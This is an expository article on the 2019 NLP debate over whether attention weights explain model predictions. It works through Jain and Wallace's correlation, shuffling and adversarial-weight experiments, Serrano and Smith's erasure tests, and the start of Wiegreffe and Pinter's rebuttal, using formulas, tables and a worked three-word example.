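# The dispute over attention as explanation in NLP, and what mechanistic interpretability took from it

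## Attention weights and how they came to be read as explanations, 2014 to 2018

Attention is a component of neural networks that gives each part of an input a weight and then takes a weighted average of the parts. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) took it up from 2014 because it made machine translation more accurate. Many also began to display the weight on each word as shaded text, to show which words had led a network to its output. In 2019 a dispute broke out over whether this practice was sound. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) reported that the weights largely fail to explain predictions. *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) answered that the experiments did not show this. The underlying problem, for anyone who explains a network by pointing at its parts, is how to tell a correct explanation from one that merely looks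 right. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out from a network's internal parts the computation that produces its behaviour, has the same problem.

### From words to a prediction

Attention weights go back to Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. Earlier translation networks encoded the whole source sentence as one vector (a list of numbers) of fixed length, and their translations got worse as sentences got longer. Bahdanau and colleagues' network kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted average of those vectors for each word of the translation. On an English-to-French test, the BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, rose from 17.82 to 26.75 for networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

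The classifiers at the centre of the 2019 dispute used the same step for a simpler task, labelling texts, for example marking a film review as "positive" or "negative". A lookup table first turns each of the $T$ words into a vector, the word's embedding. A BiLSTM, a type of recurrent network, then reads the embeddings one at a time, once from left to right and once from right to left, and keeps a running summary in each pass. Joining the two summaries at position $t$ gives the hidden state $h_t$, a vector that represents the word in its context rather than the word alone. Bahdanau and colleagues had already noted that each such vector carries information about the whole input, with a strong focus on the nearby words.

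Next, a scoring function compares every hidden state with a query vector $Q$. In question answering the query represents the question. In plain classification the network can learn it during training, and Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, suggest reading it as the fixed question "what is the informative word". The main version in Jain and Wallace's experiments, which they took from Bahdanau and colleagues, is

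$$\phi(h_t,Q)=v^\top\tanh(W_1h_t+W_2Q),$$

where $v$, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned parameters. The softmax function turns the $T$ scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{\exp\,\phi(h_t,Q)}{\sum_{k}\exp\,\phi(h_k,Q)}.$$

The weighted average $h_\alpha=\sum_t\alpha_t h_t$ represents the entire text. The final layer takes the dot product of this average with a learned vector $\theta$ and converts the result into a probability, $\hat y=\sigma(\theta\cdot h_\alpha)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ when there are two labels.

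Take a review of three words: "funny, tender, overlong". Everything before the final squeeze is a sum, since $\theta\cdot h_\alpha=\sum_t\alpha_t(\theta\cdot h_t)$, so each hidden state makes its own contribution to the score for "positive". Let the three contributions be 2, 2 and −1. Let the scoring function return about 2.08, 0 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The score is then

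$$0.8\times 2+0.1\times 2+0.1\times(-1)=1.7,$$

and $\sigma(1.7)$ is about 0.85. (Equal weights would have given a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73.) An attention heatmap, which displays the text with each word shaded by its weight, would show "funny" dark and the other two words equally pale. Yet "tender" pushes the score up by 0.2 and "overlong" pulls it down by 0.1. What enters the prediction is a product of weight and content, and the heatmap shows only the weight.

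Most later language models are transformers, which rely on attention much more than the BiLSTM classifier does. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrent network, leaving attention as the only way for information to pass between positions. The model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, has six layers with eight attention heads each. In every head, each position has its own query and its own set of weights over all positions. A 20-word sentence therefore gets 6 × 8 × 20 × 20 = 19,200 weights from the encoder, compared with 20 from the BiLSTM classifier. From the second layer on, the vectors that those weights average are already mixtures of other positions. A head also transforms what it passes along, so its weights determine where it reads from but not what it passes along. Vaswani and colleagues still suggested, as a side benefit, that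 such models might be easier to interpret, and printed some heads' weights as examples. The 2019 exchange did not test that suggestion, because its experiments used BiLSTMs with a single attention layer and some simpler networks for comparison.

### The heatmap as an explanation

Bahdanau and colleagues were the first in this line of work to plot the weights. Plotting them made sense for translation, where most output words have counterparts in the source, so a reader who knows both languages can check the plot. When their network rendered "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the weights moved ahead to "Area" for "zone" and then back one word at a time. They described the plots only as an intuitive way to inspect the alignment between the two sentences.

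The practice of reading attention weights as explanations grew as attention spread to other tasks. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) trained a network to caption photographs and overlaid its attention weights on the images as bright patches. They presented these maps as an "extra layer of interpretability" because the patches matched human intuition about where to look. They also used the maps to get a sense of why the network wrote wrong captions. For text classification, where the label has no counterpart word in the input, Yang and colleagues explicitly made the stronger claim that attention gives insight into which words and sentences contribute to the decision. Their heatmaps of restaurant reviews highlighted "delicious" and "amazing".

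Besides showing heatmaps, Yang and colleagues plotted the weight on the word "good" across reviews with one to five stars and found that it rose with the rating. This is decent evidence that the weights respond to context, but not that they account for the rating. If anything, another comparison in the same work suggests that they mostly don't. Replacing the learned attention with a plain average lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points on the six datasets, so most of the performance did not depend on the weights shown in the heatmaps.

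In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) wrote that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models", a sentence that later came to represent the practice of reading attention as explanation. Jain and Wallace quote it as a summary of the common view but omit the rest, which limits the claim by saying it holds "at least" for tasks that align inputs with outputs, such as translation or summarization. Li and colleagues offered their own method partly for tasks that attention does not model well. Jain and Wallace left translation out of their experiments, so the claim they tested barely overlaps with the sentence they quoted. Yang and colleagues did hold the view that Jain and Wallace were attacking, and *Investigating how well contextual features are captured by bi-directional recurrent neural network* (2017)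 makes the same general remark that attention helps explain neural models, without the limit and with nearly the same citations.

Health care had the most practical motive, since a doctor may want to know why a program predicts a disease. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built a model to predict heart failure from the records of about 263,000 patients. They described it as clinically interpretable because its attention identifies the influential past visits. Jain and Wallace fairly list this among the claims that attention provides interpretability, but RETAIN's design already takes account of much of their later objection. Choi and colleagues warned that the recurrent network in a standard attention model hinders interpretation because it mixes the inputs before the weights are applied. They therefore used recurrent networks only to produce the weights, and kept the content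 of each visit as a linear function of the recorded codes. Because the weights alone show, in their words, "which visit is influential in prediction but not why", they multiplied weight by content to get the contribution of each diagnosis or drug, with the weights held fixed.

Both sides of the 2019 exchange had made such claims. In *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016) wrote that their model "naturally provides explanations for its predictions", which Jain and Wallace acknowledge in a footnote. Byron Wallace co-wrote both papers. The 2016 model represents a document as a weighted sum of sentence vectors, where each weight is the estimated probability that a human annotator would have marked the sentence as a reason for the label. The case for reading these weights as explanations was somewhat stronger than for a BiLSTM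 heatmap, because the convolutional network, which scans short runs of words, computed each vector from a single sentence, so each weight applied to that sentence alone.

Sarah Wiegreffe's earlier claim is more instructive because it was tested. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained another convolutional network to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries, with a separate set of attention weights for each of 8,922 codes. For 100 predicted codes, they took the four-word phrase with the highest weight, added five words on either side, and asked a physician whether the snippet adequately explained the code. The physician also saw snippets from three other methods, without being told which method had produced each snippet.

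| Source of the snippet | Informative (of 100) | Highly informative (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 46 | 22 |
| Word overlap with the code's description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Convolutional network without attention | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues concluded that attention identifies meaningful explanations. But the method in the second row doesn't use the network at all. It only looks for the phrase most similar to the official description of the code, and the physician rated its snippets about as highly as attention's. The comparison favored this method somewhat, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the roughly 12% of cases in which it found no match. The ratings can show that a snippet would be useful to a doctor, but not that the network used it.

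Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the usual definitions of plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Faithfulness is much harder to test, and much of the field was working on it in 2020. Nearly all the support for heatmaps before 2019 was evidence of plausibility, and most of it was informal. Even in 2025, *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* counted few proper studies of how plausible attention maps in NLP are.

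### Measures for checking the weights

At least one group had doubts about reading attention as explanation before 2019. Ghaeini, Fern and Tadepalli (2018), in *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based Neural Models*, studied natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Beside each attention map, they plotted how strongly the decision depended on each attention score. For one contradictory pair, this second map highlighted the match between "is playing" and "taking a nap", while the attention map alone showed little. They gave only a handful of examples, but later experiments took the same form. Those experiments compared attention weights with a feature importance measure, a score, not derived from the attention weights, for how much each input word affects the output.

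The two common measures of this kind are older. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, adapted gradient importance from work on images. It is the size of the derivative of the output with respect to the input word,

$$g_t=\left|\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_t}\right|,$$

or how fast the prediction changes under a very small change to that word's input. Jain and Wallace compute it with the attention weights frozen, so a word gets no credit for any effect it has by shifting the weights. Leave-one-out importance is cruder and easier to grasp. Delete word $t$, run the network again, and record how far the prediction moves. The erasure method of Li and colleagues in 2016 does this too, measuring the move by the change in the log-likelihood of the correct label.

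For simplicity, we can assume that deleting a word from the three-word review leaves the other hidden states unchanged (which a BiLSTM doesn't guarantee) and that the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Deleting "funny" then lowers the probability from 0.85 to 0.62, a change of 0.22 before rounding. Deleting "overlong" changes it by about 0.035, but deleting "tender", which had the same attention weight, changes it by only 0.004 because the average hardly shifts without it. Neither answer is wrong, because leave-one-out importance and attention weights measure different things, even in a network small enough to work out by hand. Jain and Wallace themselves say they don't regard the importance measures as ground truth.

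To compare two such lists of scores, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of words and asks whether both lists put the two in the same order. With $C$ pairs in agreement, $D$ in disagreement and no ties among $n$ words,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's $\tau$ ranges from −1 for opposite rankings through 0 for no correspondence to 1 for identical ones. Three words form three pairs, so if two rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, $\tau$ is 0.33. The film reviews in Jain and Wallace's data average 179 words, and a review of that length has 15,931 pairs. Every pair counts equally, so a swap between two filler words lowers $\tau$ as much as a swap between the two words that matter most.

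Two more measures compare distributions, meaning lists of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Total variation distance (TVD) records how far a prediction has moved. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of label probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\tfrac12\sum_i|\hat y_{1i}-\hat y_{2i}|.$$

With two labels this is just the change in the probability of "positive", so the deletion of "funny" above has a TVD of 0.22. For attention weights both sides of the dispute used the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which measures how far each set of weights lies from the midpoint of the two, $\bar\alpha=(\alpha_1+\alpha_2)/2$:

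$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\tfrac12\sum_t\alpha_{1t}\ln\frac{\alpha_{1t}}{\bar\alpha_t}+\tfrac12\sum_t\alpha_{2t}\ln\frac{\alpha_{2t}}{\bar\alpha_t}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when they put all their weight on different words. For example, the JSD between the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and three equal weights is about 0.12. A high JSD with a total variation distance (TVD) near zero means that the heatmap has changed almost completely but the prediction has hardly changed.

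## The critiques by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith, early 2019

Two groups independently tested attention heatmaps in early 2019. Jain and Wallace checked whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance, and whether different weights would have changed the prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed the items with the highest weights and counted how often the network's decision changed. Both groups worked mainly with recurrent networks, and neither tested a transformer.

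Reading an attention heatmap as an explanation assumes that the dark words are responsible for the output. Jain and Wallace reasoned that, if so, attention weights should correlate with feature importance measures, and changing the weights should change the prediction accordingly. If the prediction doesn't change accordingly, the alternative weights are "equally plausible as explanations". They presented these as properties one might expect of an explanation, not as a definition of faithfulness, and set no minimum for the correlation.

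Jain and Wallace open with a scathing film review that a BiLSTM gives a 0.01 probability of being positive. The attention heatmap highlights "waste". If the attention weights are changed to highlight "was" instead, the same network still returns 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that presenting either heatmap as the explanation is misleading, because "waste" and "was" cannot both be the main reason for the prediction.

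Jain and Wallace ran experiments on eight classification datasets and two question-answering datasets. Seven of the classification tasks have two labels: the sentiment of film reviews (one dataset of single sentences, one of full reviews), drug reactions in tweets, hockey or baseball posts, business or world news, and two diagnoses from hospital discharge summaries. The eighth is natural language inference. The main network was the BiLSTM classifier with a single attention layer. They also tried the scoring function that transformers use, a scaled dot product, and got comparable results. That version still used one set of weights over the hidden states of a BiLSTM, so the result is not evidence about transformers.

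### Correlation with gradients and leave-one-out

For each test text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out importance. They then computed Kendall's $\tau$ between the attention ranking and each of the other two. The average correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on the full IMDB film reviews, but only about 0.1 on the hockey and baseball posts from 20 Newsgroups.

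An earlier version of the paper has slightly different values but shows the same pattern. The table gives some of its results, with one figure per label where there are two labels.

| Dataset | Average length in words | $\tau$ with gradients | $\tau$ with leave-one-out | Texts with a significant gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentences | 19 | 0.31, 0.37 | 0.27, 0.28 | 42%, 52% |
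| Film reviews (IMDB) | 179 | 0.36, 0.34 | 0.33, 0.30 | 99%, 98% |
| Hockey or baseball | 115 | 0.18, 0.11 | 0.08, 0.16 | 61%, 47% |
| Type of anemia | 2,188 | 0.48, 0.50 | 0.47, 0.49 | 100%, 100% |
| Questions on CNN news | 761 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 95% |

The last column depends heavily on text length. Review sentences and full reviews have nearly the same average $\tau$, but the correlation is statistically significant in about half of the sentences and in almost all of the full reviews, because a long text has many more pairs of words. Significance is therefore a poor guide to how well the rankings agree. It does count against the abstract's description of attention weights as "frequently uncorrelated" with gradients, because in 17 of the 21 groups in that version's results, a majority of texts showed a significant correlation. The answer Jain and Wallace give in their introduction, "Only weakly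 and inconsistently", fits the numbers better.

Jain and Wallace froze the attention weights when they computed gradients because they wanted to know how much the output moves when a word changes slightly while the network pays it "the same amount of attention" as the heatmap shows. The derivative for the two-label classifier is then

$$\frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial x_t}=\hat y(1-\hat y)\sum_{s}\alpha_s\,\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}.$$

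The sum runs over all positions $s$ because each hidden state in a BiLSTM depends on every word. A word with almost no attention weight can therefore have a large gradient if it affects the hidden state of a neighbour with a large weight. Leave-one-out importance does include a word's effect on the attention weights, since the network recomputes them for the shortened text.

The published paper also includes a much simpler network, which transforms each word's embedding separately and then takes the attention-weighted average. On the IMDB reviews, its correlation with gradients was about 0.65, against 0.37 for the BiLSTM. Some of this agreement is built in, because when $h_s$ depends only on word $s$, every term but one drops out of the sum in the formula, and the gradient of word $t$ is its attention weight multiplied by something else. The comparison still shows that $\tau$ can be fairly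 high on texts of this length and that the mixing of words inside the BiLSTM accounts for much of the gap. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019), a follow-up from the same group, found the same contrast on medical records, with only a modest correlation for the BiLSTM and a higher one for a simple projection of each word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the work convincing and directed their rebuttal at other parts. Others were less sure that Kendall's $\tau$ was the right measure. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* that the order of the many words with tiny weights adds a lot of noise. They used Pearson's correlation instead, which compares the values themselves, so words with large weights count for more. For an ordinary LSTM, the average correlation between attention and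 gradients was 0.80 on the IMDB reviews and 0.72 on the hockey and baseball posts, where Jain and Wallace had found a $\tau$ of about 0.1. It was only 0.19 for deciding whether two questions mean the same. But on several of the disputed datasets, attention and gradients seem to pick out many of the same prominent words and to disagree mostly about the rest. Since people look mainly at the darkest words in a heatmap, a low $\tau$ over the entire text is weaker evidence against heatmaps than it first appears.

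It is also unclear what attention should be compared with. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) repeated the test on BiLSTMs with five newer importance measures. On the IMDB reviews, attention's $\tau$ with the five measures was between 0.20 and 0.25, while the measures agreed with one another at 0.56 or more. The results on natural language inference were much less clear. One of the five measures, LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the text, agreed with the other four at 0.16 to 0.27. Attention agreed with the same four at 0.25 to 0.32, so LIME would fail by this standard too. Disagreement with other measures counts against attention only where those measures agree among themselves, so the correlation case against attention is fairly good for film reviews and poor for sentence pairs.

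Jain and Wallace expected attention to work better on some tasks than on others. In the hospital records, a single word such as "diabetic" almost determines the label, so it should get both a high weight and a large gradient. In question answering, the answer is a snippet of the text. Sentiment and inference depend on the input in subtler ways, and they remark that an explanation would be most useful in these cases. The news questions don't fit this account well, with a $\tau$ of only 0.19. However, $\tau$ compares pairs of words, and an article has 761 words on average, so agreement about the answer affects only a tiny fraction of the pairs.

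### Shuffled weights

The remaining experiments tested the other property, that a change in the attention weights should change the prediction. In the simpler one, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the weights among the words and kept the hidden states and the final layer fixed. They did this 100 times for each text and took the median change in the prediction, measured as total variation distance (TVD). For the scathing review the median was 0.006. They then plotted the medians against the largest weight in each text. If a network relies on one or two words, shuffling the weights should change its prediction a lot, yet in many texts with a very large top weight the prediction hardly changed.

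The three-word review from earlier, "funny, tender, overlong", shows both why this can happen and what a median can hide. The words contribute 2, 2 and −1 to the score for "positive", and the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Swapping the first two weights gives

$$0.1\times 2+0.8\times 2+0.1\times(-1)=1.7,$$

exactly as before. Over all possible shuffles, the weight of 0.8 lands on "funny" or "tender" two times out of three and the score stays at 1.7. The third time it lands on "overlong", the score drops to −0.4 and the probability of "positive" drops from 0.85 to 0.40, which reverses the decision. The median change is zero all the same.

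In a review of 179 words, a large weight nearly always lands on some quite different word, so a small median means that most hidden states would have served about as well as the one the network weighted most. Mohankumar and colleagues explain this by the similarity of the hidden states. Write each hidden state as the plain average of all of them plus a remainder, $h_t=\bar h+d_t$. Because the weights sum to 1,

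$$h_\alpha=\bar h+\sum_t\alpha_t d_t,$$

and the weights affect only the second term. If the remainders are small, the network can't do much with its attention whatever the weights are. Mohankumar and colleagues measured the similarity by the average cosine between each hidden state and $\bar h$, which is 1 when all of them point the same way. In ordinary LSTMs it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets. On the IMDB reviews it was 0.69, compared with 0.08 for vectors in random directions.

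They then trained LSTMs with an added penalty for similar hidden states. On the IMDB reviews this brought the figure down to 0.08 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, from 89.5% to 88.5%. In the new networks, shuffling the weights changed the output substantially. So Jain and Wallace had observed a property of the particular encoder and its training, which a fairly small change in training could remove. The heatmaps of the ordinary networks are still poor explanations, because if nearly any set of weights would have led to the same prediction, the weights can't be much of the reason for it. Yang and colleagues had already found in 2016 that a plain average could replace learned attention with little loss of accuracy, which also suggests that the particular weights matter little.

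This makes the shuffling experiment Jain and Wallace's most direct evidence, though its result doesn't carry over to other kinds of network. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that shuffling the weights made little difference to classifiers that read a single text, but substantially degraded models built on self-attention, the type of attention in transformers.

The BiLSTM results also included an exception. When the network predicted that a patient had diabetes, rightly or wrongly, shuffling the attention weights changed the prediction a great deal. Jain and Wallace again put this down to a few words that almost always indicate the diagnosis, since the network loses that evidence when shuffling takes weight away from them.

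### The search for adversarial attention

A random shuffle may miss alternative weights that do preserve the prediction. Jain and Wallace therefore searched for adversarial attention directly. For each text they looked for $k$ sets of weights that differ as much as possible from the original weights $\hat\alpha$, and also from one another, while every prediction stays within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the original $\hat y$:

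$$\max\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha\big)+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y^{(i)},\hat y\big)\le\varepsilon.$$

The tolerance was 0.01 for text classification but 0.05 for question answering, because small shifts across many possible answers add up to a comparatively large TVD. In practice they replaced the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it and optimized the weights with gradient methods. For each text they recorded the largest Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) from the original weights among the sets of weights that stayed within the tolerance.

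In a large share of texts, the result was close to 0.69, the highest possible value. The search had moved nearly all the weight to different words while changing the prediction by less than a percentage point. This was only slightly harder when the original weights were concentrated on one word, and every dataset had many texts where the largest weight was high but a very different alternative existed.

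For the three-word review, swapping the first two weights produces a modest example, with a JSD of 0.31 and no change in the score. Weights of 0, 0.9 and 0.1 raise the JSD to 0.46 and leave the score at 1.7. The JSD can't get much higher, because "tender" already had some weight and the weight on "overlong" has to stay at about 0.1.

Longer texts leave far more room for alternative weights. When there are two labels, the prediction depends on the weights only through a single number, the weighted average of the words' contributions. A review of 179 words has 178 weights that can vary freely (the last one follows from the rest), and keeping the prediction the same imposes only one condition on them. An alternative that puts no weight on the words that originally received the attention exists whenever some of the other words contribute at least the required average and some contribute no more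 than it. If the hidden states are nearly alike, as Mohankumar and colleagues found, a text will often have many words of both kinds. The near-maximal divergences are therefore much less surprising than the paired heatmaps make them look.

The same reasoning explains why the diabetes cases were an exception here too. An average can't be higher than its largest term, so if only the words around "diabetic" contribute strongly to a positive diagnosis, no set of weights on other words can reach the same score. The search found only weights close to the original for patients with the diagnosis, but very different weights for patients without it, whose records had no such evidence.

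The search does show that one cannot infer the weights from the prediction. Whether it also shows that the original weights explain nothing depends on whether the network could have produced the alternatives. Jain and Wallace set each weight by hand, without requiring that the trained scoring function be able to produce the resulting pattern, and this was one of Wiegreffe and Pinter's main objections. The example of "funny" and "tender" shows another weakness in the inference. Both words support the decision, and the network could have relied on either, but it could still be correct to say that it relied mostly on "funny".

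### The limits that Jain and Wallace stated

In the revised, published paper, Jain and Wallace concede much of this. They decline to treat gradients as ground truth, and they accept that irrelevant words may add noise to Kendall's $\tau$ and lower it artificially. They also acknowledge that the adversarial weights may be unlikely under the model. Their experiments cover only a handful of types of attention and leave out text generation tasks such as translation.

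Jain and Wallace word their claim more strongly in some places than in others. In the body of the earlier version, they call attention's ability to explain predictions "at best, questionable". In the abstract, they write that attention weights "largely do not" provide meaningful explanations, but two sentences later they write, without qualification, that "standard attention modules do not". The title, *Attention is not Explanation*, is stronger still, since it isn't limited to any type of network or task and makes no exception for the diabetes cases, where attention behaved much as a reader of heatmaps would expect. The evidence supports a narrower claim that, in BiLSTM classifiers with one attention layer, the attention ranking of words usually agrees only weakly with two other rankings, and very different weights would often have led to the same prediction.

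Later work has mostly described the scope as limited to classifiers. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), the debate was mostly about simple BiLSTM classifiers. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) presents the finding as one about classifiers and still calls the wider question contested.

### Serrano and Smith's erasure test

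Some of the disagreement between attention and gradients arises because the encoder mixes the words together before attention is applied. Serrano and Smith removed the encoder from the comparison by testing only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors that the attention layer receives, which they describe as the lowest standard one might expect attention to meet. A heatmap that fails this test is unlikely to be a good guide to words, and even one that passes could mislead people about them.

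Their method was an erasure test inside the network. They set the weight of one or more items to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and reran the final layer. Without the rescaling, the vector for the text would shrink towards zero, unlike anything the final layer had received in training. They then compared the two outputs and noted whether the most probable label had changed, which they call a decision flip. This test uses the network's own ranking and measures the effect of removing the top items, whereas the adversarial search relies on an invented heatmap.

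Serrano and Smith trained 24 classifiers, one for each combination of four datasets, two network designs and three encoder options. The datasets were Yahoo Answers questions in ten topics, IMDB film reviews with ten possible ratings, and Amazon and Yelp reviews with five. The first design was the hierarchical one of Yang and colleagues, which uses one attention layer to combine words into sentences and a second to combine sentences into a document. Serrano and Smith tested only the weights on sentences in these networks. The second design had one attention layer over all the words. The encoder options were a recurrent network that reads in both directions, a convolutional network that mixes each word or sentence only with its close neighbours, and no encoder.

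In the first test they removed either the item with the highest weight or another item chosen at random. The table shows the percentage of test texts for which each removal changed the decision of the hierarchical networks with recurrent encoders. In these networks, the items are sentences.

| Dataset | Only removing the top sentence | Only removing the random sentence | Both removals | Neither removal |
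|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two removals changed the decision, it was the removal of the top-weighted sentence in 74% to 90% of cases, so the weights do contain information about importance. Removing the top-weighted item also nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing the random one, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties in weight. But Serrano and Smith found it "somewhat startling" that removing the top-weighted sentence left the decision unchanged in 86% to 91% of texts, even though these networks usually had ten or fewer sentences to use. They suggest this is partly because texts repeat information. A question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that each reveal its topic.

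Not all of that 86% to 91% counts against attention, because most of these decisions don't depend on any single item, however the items are ranked. When Serrano and Smith repeated the test with the sentence that a gradient-based ranking put first, removing it left the decision unchanged almost as often, in 84% to 91% of texts. In 14 of the 24 networks, removing the top item by gradient changed the decision less often than removing the top item by attention.

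### Removing several items in order

In a fairer comparison, Serrano and Smith erased items from the top of each ranking downwards until the decision changed. They reasoned that a good ranking should require few removals. Ideally, they would have compared the result with the smallest set of items that changes the decision, but finding that set means trying every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional item. Instead, they compared attention with three other rankings: a random one, one based on the gradient of the predicted label's probability with respect to each attention weight, and one based on that gradient multiplied by the weight. If another ranking often changed the decision with fewer removals, attention could not have been picking out the smallest set.

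The three-word review shows how the rankings differ. The gradients with respect to the attention weights are proportional to the words' contributions, which are 2 for "funny", 2 for "tender" and −1 for "overlong". The gradient ranking therefore removes "funny" and "tender" first, which leaves only "overlong" and makes the decision negative. Attention also ranks "funny" first, but it ties "tender" with "overlong". If "overlong" is removed second, only "tender" remains, and the score is more positive than it was with all three words. Multiplying each gradient by its weight gives values proportional to 1.6, 0.2 and −0.1, which are the terms that add up to the score.

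Removing items in order of attention often flipped the decision sooner than removing them in random order, but usually later than removing them in order of gradient. In ten of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the texts on which gradients were faster outnumbered those on which attention was faster by at least 1.6 to 1. Serrano and Smith left out texts whose decision did not change even when they replaced everything with a vector of zeros.

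The gradient ranking had an advantage over attention because gradients have a sign. It put items that support the decision first and items that oppose it last, whereas an attention weight is never negative and can be high for either kind. Serrano and Smith mention the related limit that their test counts items as important only if they support the chosen label, although high weights could instead be expected to mark the items that push hardest towards any label. Attention may therefore have done worse partly because its weights cannot show whether an item supports or opposes the decision. People who read a heatmap as the reasons for a decision expect it to show this, however, so the result still counts against the usual way of reading heatmaps.

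Whichever ranking they used, including those based on gradients, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a surprisingly large part of the text before the model's decision changed. The effect was strongest in the networks with a recurrent encoder and one attention layer over hundreds of words. In many texts the decision changed only after they had removed many words with tiny weights, even though softmax concentrates most of the weight on a few words. Serrano and Smith add that an explanation that needs hundreds of words would be of little use to anyone, even if it were correct.

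Serrano and Smith suspected that the recurrent encoder spread the evidence from a few words across the hidden states of many others. Their results without a recurrent encoder support this. With convolutional encoders, which mix only close neighbours, the networks with attention over words changed their decisions after far fewer removals. With no encoder, the share of items that had to be removed to change a decision fell sharply, and ranking items by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradients, or better.

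In the hierarchical networks for Amazon reviews, removing only the top sentence changed 10% of decisions with a recurrent encoder, 18% with a convolutional one and 40% with none. Removing a random sentence instead changed 5%, 10% and 20%. Decisions were therefore more fragile without a recurrent encoder, but the top sentence remained about twice as likely as a random one to change them. The longer removals, where attention caught up with gradients, are better evidence that the encoder has an effect.

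Mohankumar and colleagues later repeated the erasure test and again found that predictions flipped late in ordinary LSTMs on several datasets, but much earlier in networks they had trained to keep their hidden states distinct. In question answering, however, even the ordinary LSTM tended to put its attention weight on the answer word, and erasing that word changed its answer.

Serrano and Smith suggest that the spreading of evidence across hidden states might partly explain why Jain and Wallace could change the attention weights so freely. The two groups' results fit together well. In a recurrent network, the hidden state at "waste" also carries information about other words, and much of what the network needs from "waste" is available in other hidden states. A heatmap that assigns the state's weight to the word is therefore wrong regardless of how the attention layer works.

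Serrano and Smith also cautioned that they had tested only classification, and only the final attention layer of each network. A decision flip would be too crude a signal in translation or language modelling, where almost any intervention changes the next word. They also thought that multi-head attention or self-attention might behave differently.

In the abstract of "Is Attention Interpretable?", Serrano and Smith are milder than Jain and Wallace, writing that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of input components but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". This fairly summarizes their results, in which attention weights usually identified important components better than a random choice but often worse than gradients. The last sentence of their conclusion is harsher. They write that attention may yet be interpretable in other ways, but "as an importance ranking ..."

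## The rebuttal by Wiegreffe and Pinter, August 2019

The exchange began on blogs, when Yuval Pinter answered Jain and Wallace in a post already titled "Attention is not not Explanation" and a reply followed on Sarthak Jain's blog. Jain and Wiegreffe (2023) summarized both posts in their joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* Pinter argued that "explanation" can mean many things, including the stories people make up afterwards to justify what they did. Pinter also objected that rank correlation isn't always the right measure, that the critique lacked baselines, and that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights without changing the part of the network that computes them.

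Jain conceded that the critics had assumed any explanation must be faithful without making this clear enough, and that the objection to rank correlation had some force. Jain also agreed that researchers should study the component that computes the weights, rather than a heatmap, and then asked, "But then why show heat-maps over a handful of examples?" The question is fair, because a heatmap shows the weights for one text and nothing of the component behind them, so an objection to treating weights in isolation applies to heatmaps as well.

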